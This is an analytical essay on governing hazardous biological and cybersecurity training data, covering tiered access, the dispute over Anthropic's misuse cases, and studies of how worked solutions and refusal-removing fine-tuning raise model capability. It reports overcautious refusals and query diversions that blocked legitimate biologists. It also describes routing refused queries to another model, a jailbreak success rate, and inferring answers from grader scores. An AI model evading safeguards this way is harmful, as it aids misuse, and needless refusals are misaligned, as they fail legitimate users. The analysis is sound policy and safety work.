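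Jassi Pannu, the proposal's senior author, replies more broadly in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access", but that nobody should post such data where anyone can download it anonymously. Steph Guerra of RAND takes much the same view in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), where she also calls for large new projects to produce biological data for curing disease. Their answer works only if the people who control access recognise legitimate work quickly.

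Biologists' experience with AI models gives some reason for doubt. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how a soap-like compound helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers.

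| Model (best setting tested) | Grade | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | $0.36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 |

The comparison used only one question and one grader, so it cannot show how often models refuse. But it is an example of a clumsy restriction that delayed a legitimate user and would have delayed an attacker no longer.

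Anthropic has conceded much of the complaint. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing, but Fable still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot yet rely on it. Anthropic argues that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. It now offers verified life scientists looser safeguards on some of its models.

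Verification is a burden that probably falls hardest on poorer institutions. A well-known university can prove its credentials more easily than a small clinic, and Anthropic does not serve some countries at all. Closed data also widens the gap, because a large company can pay experts to write its own dataset if a competitor keeps one secret, but a small laboratory probably can't. However, there is little direct evidence of the burden, and the answer obtained from DeepSeek for five cents suggests that researchers whom one company turns away may have cheap substitutes. Data holders could also waive fees and help small institutions apply.

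### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also makes a developer's safety claims hard to verify. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a test score can mislead if the model was trained on the test questions, and outsiders can't measure the overlap without information about the training data. If a developer tests its model on secret questions and announces that the model is too weak to be dangerous, the public has to trust the questions, the grading and the conclusion.

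Outside readers can find faults in a developer's risk report. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the automated research section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it relied on had problems with sample size and framing. A claim about biology could have the same faults.

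The best reply is that checking requires giving access to a few qualified people, not publishing to everyone. Publishing a test can even spoil it, which is why half of ProfBench is private. This reply satisfies advocates of openness only if the developer doesn't choose all the checkers and the checkers are free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

### The dispute over Anthropic's five cases

A public argument in September 2026 showed how much experts can disagree about the hazard itself. Anthropic's report on misuse described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that the company believed could support biological weapons development.

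| Case | Work done with Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | Weeks of planning for experiments on how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help |
| 3 | A grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity, drafted in about an hour | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
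| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with drugs as the stated goal | Let most of it through |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

Anthropic was suspicious partly because of how these people behaved. All of them evaded controls on where customers can use Claude. In the first case, civilians had apparently written the application, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They used a platform whose developer had built a way to forward questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

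The company did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of institutions, countries and some of the biological agents. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It said its classifier had let the toxin work through by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

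Some press coverage was less guarded. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "potential plots", although he also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A week later, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (The Korea Times, 2026) noted that the company's findings had met some scepticism.

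The sharpest criticism came from Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, in the journal Science. According to a summary by the Greek news site Dnews, he said many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology. Researchers often put mutations already seen in nature into a suitable virus, or a harmless imitation of one, to learn what the mutations do. Andersen also complained that Claude's safeguards can block even a request to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains.

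Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, questioned the circumstantial evidence. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has an ordinary reason to disguise his location, because AI has become an important research tool. Armies in many countries also pay for research on infectious disease because disease threatens their soldiers.

Anthropic's report contains the best answer to Andersen, which is that basic biology and weapons work can involve the same experiments. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A virologist who finds nothing unusual in an experiment may therefore be right about the experiment and still miss its purpose. But on its own, this answer would make nearly any study of a dangerous virus suspect. Anthropic must also rely on the evasion and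 the vague progress reports to distinguish these cases from legitimate research, and Koblentz offers innocent explanations for much of that behaviour.

Other specialists did not fully side with either man. Gounder (2026), a physician, said in her commentary *Anthropic report* that she was "very, very worried" and stressed the lack of legal guardrails. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, wanted companies to keep disclosing such incidents but warned that people may be overestimating how much current models can help a malicious biologist. David Gillum of Arizona State University asked how much power private companies should have over which research AI supports. Koblentz himself favours some government regulation of access, as does Filippa Lentzos of King's College London.

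Part of the disagreement may come from unequal information. Anthropic's investigators had the conversations and account records, while outside scientists had only a few paragraphs on each case. More disclosure might reduce the disagreement, but the details needed to settle it could also be hazardous to release.

Someone deciding whether to publish a worked solution has even less information than Anthropic did. Anthropic could look at who was asking and how they hid, but a publisher can't know who will read a public file and has to judge it by its content alone. The same experiment can look like basic biology to a leading virologist and a warning sign to a safety team. Advocates of release infer that a rule against publishing "hazardous" records will suppress a lot of ordinary science, depending on who applies it. Their opponents can answer that a disputed record should get a second and third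 expert opinion before anyone publishes it, since a mistaken refusal is easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

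## The case for tiered access and how the levels would work

Tiered access means sorting data by hazard and asking more of users at each higher level. Data holders cannot tell who will read a public file, but they can ask people to identify themselves before granting access. Supporters of tiered access want to keep most data open and control only a narrow, most hazardous portion. They accept that blanket restrictions hurt ordinary science and that nobody can recall a hazardous file after release. This compromise works only if holders can sort records reliably and the controls stop people who would misuse the data.

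### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal, which Turner tried out on the COVID-19 pandemic, appeared in *Science* in February, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data to keep AI from aiding weapons work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, described the levels and matched each one with technical controls. The levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. Their names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems do not correspond.

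BDL-0 covers all biological data not assigned to another level, which is the vast majority of it. A pond snail's DNA sequence, for example, would belong here. Users can access the data without any checks, store it anywhere and train models on it without review.

BDL-1 covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. A model could learn the general features of such viruses from this data. Users would apply for access and state a purpose. The provider would log each download, limit its size and watch for unusual patterns, but users could still keep a copy on their own computers.

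BDL-2 concerns virus families that can cause pandemics in animals. It covers data that links a virus to traits such as the range of species it infects or its ability to escape diagnostic tests. Users would have to prove who they are and log in with a hardware key, a small physical device. They could still take copies of the data, but each would carry a watermark, a hidden identifier that lets investigators trace a leak.

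BDL-3 applies the same idea to virus families likely to infect people, and to traits such as how easily a virus spreads and whether it resists treatment. The provider would approve each use as well as each user. The raw data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secured computing system where researchers can analyse data but not remove it.

BDL-4 covers data on variants that spread more easily, do more harm or evade immunity better than the known natural forms, in families that could cause a human pandemic. Applicants would go through screening before starting, then work in a research environment with facial recognition and a full record of where the data came from.

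Review of trained models begins with the research environments, which in practice means at BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking out the raw weights (the parameters) of a model trained on high-hazard content, because outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model. For other models, the environment's operator could require safety tests and agreed safeguards before the model leaves.

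Early evidence supports the link between training data and skill. Two biology models did worse at virus tasks after their developers left viral data out of training, though fine-tuning can restore some of the lost ability. Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless call the levels a set of hypotheses. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If sequences are enough for such predictions, the most useful data is in BDL-1, the level with the lightest controls, and the levels would need redrawing.

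The scheme covers newly created measurement data on pathogens but not expert text. It also mainly targets specialised biology models, which Pannu told Axios are the concern, rather than off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Expert reasoning data mostly trains models of the latter kind.

### Placing expert records by analogy

The levels can still serve as a template. The placements in the table are only illustrative, and Bloomfield and colleagues have not proposed anything like them. The table compares the failed PCR with a failed experiment on a virus dangerous to people.

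| Record | Failed PCR | Dangerous counterpart | Reason for the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0 | 3 | Gives the remedy for that failure |
| Worked solution | 0 | 3 | Gives the remedy and a method for the next failure |
| Critique of a wrong answer | 0 | 3 | Closes off a false lead and often points to the true cause |
| Rubric | 0 | 3 | Lists what the right answer contains |
| Step labels | 0 | 2 | Shorten the search without giving the remedy |
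| Severity rating, with its question | 0 | 2 | Shows what specialists fear |
| Verdict, without question or answer | 0 | 0 | Teaches nothing on its own |

If the failed experiment was meant to make the virus spread more easily or do more harm, every record with a 3 in the third column would rise to 4. A worked solution on growing harmless viruses might belong at level 1, since part of the method would carry over to dangerous ones.

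Some of these placements are easy to dispute. One set of step labels reveals little, but ten thousand could train a grader, so quantity matters as well as content. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want the final rules for pathogen data to specify amounts. They also want the rules to leave little to local judgement by using criteria such as virus family and data type. A clerk could check those criteria, but not whether a paragraph of advice "closes off a false lead". The quarrel between Andersen and Anthropic suggests that even specialists would disagree about that.

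The levels are also based on the assumption that data about a subject mostly teaches a model about that subject. This assumption probably holds better for measurements of one virus family than for records of reasoning. In OpenAI's work with PRM800K, a grader trained only on mathematics also picked better answers in chemistry. Sorting expert records by topic could therefore miss the general diagnostic skill a model learns from many level 0 records. But the remedy would be to restrict harmless science wholesale, which hardly anyone proposes.

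### Checking who is asking

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has a more detailed scheme for checking users of AI models trained on biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out the scheme, drawing on interviews with developers and other experts. It has four risk levels, and the check depends on whether the user gets the whole model or only sends requests to a copy that the developer runs.

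| Risk level | To receive the whole model | To send requests to a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate user | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4 (high) | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To confirm that someone is an "identifiable, legitimate user", the developer checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish that the applicant has a reason for access, staff might hold a video call, check government ID and search for publications or conference talks. For a specific project, they would read the grant documents and contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order already use similar checks, and for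 risky orders they often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

Carter and Butchello also describe a precedent for tiered access to data. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation set up tiered access to some data and tools from a study of the screening used by companies that make DNA, because the material could have helped someone get around that screening. The study appeared in Science, so readers could see the findings without the most sensitive files.

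These checks establish that a person is real, has an affiliation and has a plausible purpose. They would probably stop an anonymous amateur but would do less against a government. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases worked on grant applications or for a national programme, and such people may well have publications, colleagues and funding documents to show. Tiered access is therefore better suited to the small groups and lone actors that concern Pannu than to states.

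### Using records without receiving them

Carter and Butchello allow looser checks for a hosted copy because the developer can monitor how people use it and revoke their access. Holders of expert records can do something similar in a trusted research environment. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the example of OpenSAFELY, a system for research on patients' health records in England. Researchers send their code to the system, which runs it on the records and returns only results that have passed a check.

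Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small model can catch a larger one's errors on hazardous laboratory questions. She writes her program at home, tests it on PCR records in the same format, and submits it to the environment, which has no open connection to the internet. The program runs both models on the hazardous questions and compares the small model's verdicts with the experts'. A staff member reads the output before releasing it to make sure it contains no questions or solutions. The researcher receives a figure, such as the small model catching 71% of the errors, and may never have read any of the questions.

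This arrangement suits oversight research well, because a study of supervision often needs only a score. It is less suitable for a researcher who wants to read the cases where the small model failed and work out why, since she would need to enter the environment and read hazardous text. A system that prevents bulk copying protects most of the value of a database of viral measurements, because the database is useful mainly in bulk. It offers less protection for a worked solution, which may fit on one page that a person can photograph or remember.

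A holder could offer a lighter service, in which users submit answers and a hosted grader returns scores. However, a user could work out the correct answer from the scores in a handful of guesses, without ever seeing the rubric. With the PCR rubric, the answer that blamed the annealing temperature scored 0.27. Adding "the enzyme has expired" leaves the score at 0.27, but adding "the sample contains an inhibitor" raises it to 0.58, which reveals the diagnosis.

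Limits on requests slow this down and also hinder anyone who wants to use the grader as a training signal. In the rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a model wrote 16 answers to each of about 3,500 prompts, so one pass through the data required about 56,000 scores. At 100 scores a day, that pass would take more than 18 months. A user with fifty false accounts could finish it in under two weeks, so the limit works only if identity checks catch false accounts. The holder could also report only the average score over a whole test, which reveals almost nothing about any one question.

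### How DualChem and other private tests work now

The most common arrangement today is simpler than any of these. The holder keeps the questions, runs the tests itself and publishes the results. DualChem, the chemistry set built by Scale AI and CAISSI, is a recent example. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), government specialists advised on the scope and question categories. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, then wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked each one.

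The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and the handling of information. None contains an explicit harmful purpose, and either a graduate student or a weapons maker might ask any of them, so the wording isn't enough to tell who is asking. Scale ran more than 30 leading models on the set and reported the following.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the models | about 50% |
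| Accuracy of the best models | about 67% |
| People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, without a model | about 32% |
| Similar people with a model's help | about 48% |
| Link between spotting a risk and refusing to answer | weak |
| Agreement between models' and experts' severity ratings | weak |

The 16-point gain shows that a model helped people who already knew some chemistry. It is weaker evidence about complete beginners. Sehwag also doesn't mention whether the people without a model could search the web, and human uplift should be measured against people who could. If the people and the models faced comparable questions, those with help did no better than an average model answering alone, perhaps because they distrusted good answers or failed to recognise them. The test also measured how well people answered questions, not whether they could produce anything in a laboratory.

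Someone holding a million records would want a model to sort them into access tiers. But models given examples that experts had labelled benign or harmful still rated the severity of new cases quite differently from the experts. For now, people would have to do the sorting, or at least check it closely.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the data is held out because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. This reason concerns accuracy and applies equally to a harmless quiz. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 tests of hazardous behaviour, also keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data, but it publishes detailed scores. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt to talk Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon into helping with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success.

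Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer reveal much about what new models can do. A holder who kept such tasks secret only to keep the test accurate could then publish them. If the secrecy was because of their hazard, the holder would first have to check whether freely available models can already answer them, in which case publishing would add little hazard. The hardest tasks, where Ellison and colleagues saw most of the recent gains, would stay private under either policy.

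Testing a closed model also makes private questions less private, because the holder normally has to send every question to the model's developer. An open-weight model can run on the holder's own machines. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested four commercial chatbots for help with attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the GAO withheld its prompts and the chatbots' recipes from the public. However, the chatbots' makers had received the prompts, and the GAO later discussed more than 300 of them with one company. The holder can still keep the expert solutions and rubrics private, since they are needed only for grading, and they are usually more hazardous than the questions.

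### Embargoes that end with a patch

Some cybersecurity records need to be restricted only temporarily. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A holder of expert data could treat a worked solution about an unpatched flaw as level 4 when the expert writes it and release it some weeks after the patch.

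The extra weeks matter because, as Anthropic's misuse report described, criminals rush to exploit a flaw after a patch is released but before it is installed. Some devices never receive a patch. The maker of old hospital equipment, for example, may no longer exist, and the embargo on such flaws would have no natural end. Because the expert's method remains useful after the flaw is fixed, a holder might release the case but withhold a large collection of similar ones.

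Hazards in biology and chemistry can't be patched the way software flaws can, so the best a data holder can do is set a review date and lower the access level if the same advice has become common knowledge by then.

### What US law already controls

The US government interprets the Atomic Energy Act to mean that information on nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Biology and chemistry have no equivalent rule, so in those fields a company can usually decide who sees an expert's worked solution.

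Export controls limit that freedom. The Export Administration Regulations restrict sending abroad the technical know-how for developing or producing certain pathogens, chemicals and equipment, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a transfer. The rules exempt publicly available information and research that scientists intend to publish freely. They also include exceptions for people who report software flaws or respond to cyberattacks.

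The exemption for published work creates an incentive to publish restricted records. Because records in a restricted tier are unpublished by design, giving one to an approved scientist in another country may require a licence, while posting it publicly might not. Some holders could exclude foreign scientists altogether out of caution, while careless ones could publish the record to avoid the paperwork.

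A federal statute on explosives and weapons of mass destruction makes it a crime to distribute instructions with the intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or to give them to someone who the distributor knows intends such a use. The statute doesn't cover carelessness, so a well-meaning laboratory could publish a hazardous dataset without violating it. Much of US policy on risky biological research applies only to institutions that take government money. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind everyone, including private companies.

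### Leaks and break-ins

A tier protects a record only as long as every copy stays inside it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the data, through malice or a lost laptop, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 10% with 20 users and 63% with 200. It is therefore hard to give many people access and keep the data secret for long if each user holds a copy, which is the main argument for research environments.

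Even careful screening can miss a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who had authorised access to the pathogen, sent the lethal letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the letters' origin. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest software that would flag, for example, large downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. They also suggest planting false records that no legitimate project needs, so that opening one triggers an alarm.

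Watermarks are less promising for text. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that keeping a watermark intact through edits is hard even in genetic data. A thief can ask any chatbot to rephrase a worked solution, which removes the hidden pattern of words without losing the advice.

Suppliers are another weak point, because they often hold expert records before the developer does. Mercor confirmed a security breach in April 2026 that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on widely used open-source software, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a report that Meta suspended its projects there, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*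 (2026) reports at least seven class actions. The episode shows that a supplier of expert data can be breached through software it did not write. Nolan described claims that the attackers had also reached customers' datasets as unconfirmed, so the episode does not prove that hazardous records escaped.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts gated datasets that users can download only after accepting the owner's terms or getting approval. These gates only screen people who request access, so the data also needs protection against break-ins.

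Tiered access can still help even if records eventually leak. If a record leaks after three years, defenders may have had enough time to prepare. The leak may also reach a few criminals without reaching the public. But holders should assume that the most hazardous records will eventually leak, and take that into account when deciding whether to collect them.

### Cost and fairness

Research environments are expensive, particularly if they have enough computing power to train models. Existing ones mostly serve health researchers, whose analyses need far less of it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with usage fees to cover its running costs. Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Both proposals depend on money that nobody has yet promised. The checks also need long-term staff, which laboratories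 with high turnover will struggle to provide.

Sorting expert records by hazard may take less expert time than critics fear. An annotator needed 10 to 20 hours for one ProfBench task. If two specialists each spent 15 minutes rating its hazard level, they would add 2.5% to 5% to the expert time. The percentage would be much higher for millions of short records that each took a minute to write. For those, a holder could have experts rate a sample from each topic and then restrict or release the whole topic, accepting some mistakes.

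Fairness is harder to achieve. Carter and Butchello share the worry that identity checks favour rich, established institutions, and say users in the Global South are especially likely to lose out. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria. One wanted a person to judge applications instead of automatic checks, and another stressed free or low-cost access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted tool can widen access, because few small laboratories have the computers and skills to run a complex model themselves, even when it is openly available. That argument applies better to models than to expert records, since anyone who can read can use a worked solution.

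Flexible criteria also carry a risk, because an impostor could give the same kind of "reasonable explanation" that qualifies a clinic with no website or publications. The holder can reduce this risk by giving unfamiliar applicants hosted scores first and the text only after they have a record of ordinary use. This delays honest applicants, and an impostor willing to wait as long can still get the text.

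Scientists also have reason to fear slow and arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Some of these committees take months to answer. Researchers have complained that certain decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of study, and an appeal is difficult or impossible. The proposed board would have to meet fixed deadlines, and scientists could appeal its decisions to a neutral body. Rules that state in advance what triggers the outbreak exception might also address Turner's doubt that a panel could act in time.

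National rules would also move some work to other countries. If one country restricts a kind of record and another publishes it, the restriction burdens honest researchers in the first country without keeping the data from anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar. Expert reasoning data may be easier to control in one respect, because a small number of companies commission much of it and can write the same access terms into their contracts before the experts start work.

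## Do worked solutions make models better at dangerous tasks?

Withholding a worked solution, or putting it in a restricted tier, protects people only if the solution would have made some model more capable. Researchers can measure this gain, called model uplift, by testing a model before and after it trains on the data. They have done so repeatedly in cybersecurity and in harmless chemistry, and OpenAI has run a related experiment in biology. Most of these experiments used training data that combined reasoning with facts, another model's knowledge or practice at using tools, so readers have to infer how much the reasoning contributed to any higher score.

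### Contest write-ups as training data

Cybersecurity has the most direct evidence because of capture-the-flag contests, in which contestants look for a string of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program or website (*HackSynth*, 2024). A correct flag is evidence of a break-in, so researchers can check automatically whether a model has succeeded. After a contest, many skilled participants publish free worked solutions, called write-ups, in which they explain how they found the flag and often include the commands they tried.

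Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 contests for *Cyber-Zero*. The original programs were often no longer available, so the team simulated each contest with two copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. One copy played the contestant and saw only the challenge. The other played the computer and had the write-up and the flag. It made up plausible responses to the contestant's commands and could add a brief hint when the contestant kept making mistakes. The team kept sessions that ended with the right flag and fine-tuned smaller models on 9,464 of them. The team left out write-ups from the contests that supplied the test questions.

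A follow-up, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the simulation with working copies of 658 challenges. For 150 of these, the researchers found a matching write-up, removed the flag and put the text in the prompt as a hint. They collected 1,006 successful runs, deleted the hints and kept at most two runs per challenge, which left 486 for training.

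The table shows results for the largest model in both studies, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with the published percentages converted to whole numbers of challenges. The last column gives the score of DeepSeek-V3, which produced all the Cyber-Zero sessions and some of the CTF-Dojo runs.

| Test | Qwen3 before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
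| School level (91 challenges) | 60 | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| University level (192) | 9 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| Professional level (40) | 2 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| All (323) | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) | 98 (30.3%) |

The gains are 11.4 and 9.9 percentage points. Nearly all of the extra successes came from school and university challenges, and the five at professional level are too few to support a strong conclusion. DeepSeek's own skill accounts for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because the trained model outperformed DeepSeek overall. The hints and the choice to train only on successes may also have helped.

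Some of the gain also came from learning to use the tools. A small model that other researchers had trained for ordinary programming solved none of the challenges at first, mainly because it failed to follow the instructions. After Cyber-Zero's training it solved 16.7%. But practice with the tools probably does not explain all of the gain. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it scored 58.2% on the school-level test, slightly below the 60.4% it had scored before that training. With all the challenges it reached 73.6%. The same model scored 71.4% after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 runs, which suggests that a few hundred records checked on real software can improve a model about as much as thousands of simulated ones.

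The second study also contains a cleaner comparison, in which six models attempted the 658 challenges with and without write-ups in the prompt. The write-ups were the only difference, and they raised the average number solved from 168 to 217. Only 150 challenges had a write-up, so the 49 extra successes equal about a third of that number. However, each model was reading about the problem it had to solve, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would do better on a different problem. Zhuo and colleagues call write-ups crucial for training, but this result supports a narrower claim, that hints produce more successful runs to train on.

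### Reasoning, commands and bare facts

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning. The team studied one stage of an attack, in which someone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer tries to gain full control of it. A larger model solved thousands of practice cases, and the team turned the same sessions into three kinds of training record, which kept the model's full reasoning, a shortened version of it, or only the commands and their results. The team also varied whether the larger model had seen the solution beforehand.

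The best training records kept the full reasoning and came from sessions in which the larger model had worked without the solution. Fine-tuning on 2,000 such records raised a small model's success rate from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. All eight of the final model's failures in 120 test runs came from its ten attempts on the one family of weaknesses that the team had kept out of training. The training seems to have taught methods for particular kinds of weakness more than a general ability to break in.

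A model wrote the reasoning in this experiment, so the result may not apply to reasoning written by human experts. But it raises a doubt about how companies commission worked solutions, because an expert who already knows the answer may write a tidy account that leaves out the search for it, and the search may be the most useful part for training a model.

Experts' own text can have a large effect too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a system whose developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 write-ups, after which it matched a model ten times its size. The survey also gives a reason to treat contest scores with care. When researchers compared the same agent on an old set of challenges and in live contests, they found 71 cases in which it had recalled a flag from its training data. Without those cases, its average success rate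 fell by 29%.

Sometimes a model needs only a fact to do better at a dangerous task. The same survey describes a test in which GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 real software flaws. It succeeded 87% of the time when it had the public description of the flaw, and 7% of the time without it. The descriptions were not worked solutions. GPT-4 could already turn a known flaw into an attack, but it needed to be told what the flaw was.

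Extra facts made much less difference in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025). Experts wrote a format for each type of security question, and a language model rewrote the training answers to fit. A small model trained on the rewritten answers averaged 71.1% across nine tests. When the rewriting model could also look up source documents, the average rose to only 72.7%. General reference material may repeat what a model has already read, whereas a description of a particular flaw supplies information that nobody can work out quickly.

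The contest experiments of 2025 are useful as evidence about training data, but their scores are too out of date to show how dangerous AI hacking is in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, solved every run in the Linux test. Normann and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and that AI systems found most of the April flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Open-weight models have improved as well. *CyberFactory* (2026) presents one that solved 58.1% of a test based on real flaws in open-source software, against 29.6% for the model it started from. A system guided by a written procedure for analysing flaws produced its training sessions, and the finished model no longer needed the procedure.

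### Why gpt-oss learned little from solved challenges

The gains also depend on what a model can already do. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. For cybersecurity, they trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional contests rose by less than the margin of error.

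They also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs from a stronger internal model that had solved many of the challenges, much as Zhuo and colleagues had done with Qwen3. This produced no improvement. In harder tests, which required a chain of steps across a simulated network, every version scored zero unless it was given hints.

Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to carry out long tasks, so it had little left to learn from a few hundred more examples. Qwen3 probably had more to learn about such tasks. After training on similar records, Qwen3 solved 37 more challenges and gpt-oss showed no measurable improvement, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different tests. A data holder therefore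 can't give a file a single uplift figure that applies to every model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test in biology

The biology half of the study comes closest to directly testing hazardous expert data. The training mixture contained public science question sets and several of OpenAI's own, including one on tacit knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It also contained web research practice, public laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, and examples that rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse.

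OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher |
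| Free response | Long answers on biological threats, scored with rubrics | Lower |
| ProtocolQA | Errors planted in public protocols | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failures in procedures that experts have used but that are not online | Lower |
| Four tests by SecureBio | Pathogens, molecular biology and virology | About the same overall |

In OpenAI's in-house tests, the fine-tuned model's biology scores rose substantially during training but stayed below o3's on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold, though OpenAI was judging its own product. SecureBio's outside tests were somewhat less reassuring, since they put the model level with o3.

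Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals and from web browsing. This was clearest on the free-response test, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one exceeded the human expert baseline of 20%. Much of the knowledge behind the answers was already in the model or on the web.

In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding errors in protocols, so the researchers built training data specifically for that task. The model still didn't reach the expert baseline of 54%. This is weak evidence that such data does little, because a model planted the errors and no expert explained them. The full training mixture also contained few worked solutions by experts, so the scores don't show what effect a large collection of them would have had.

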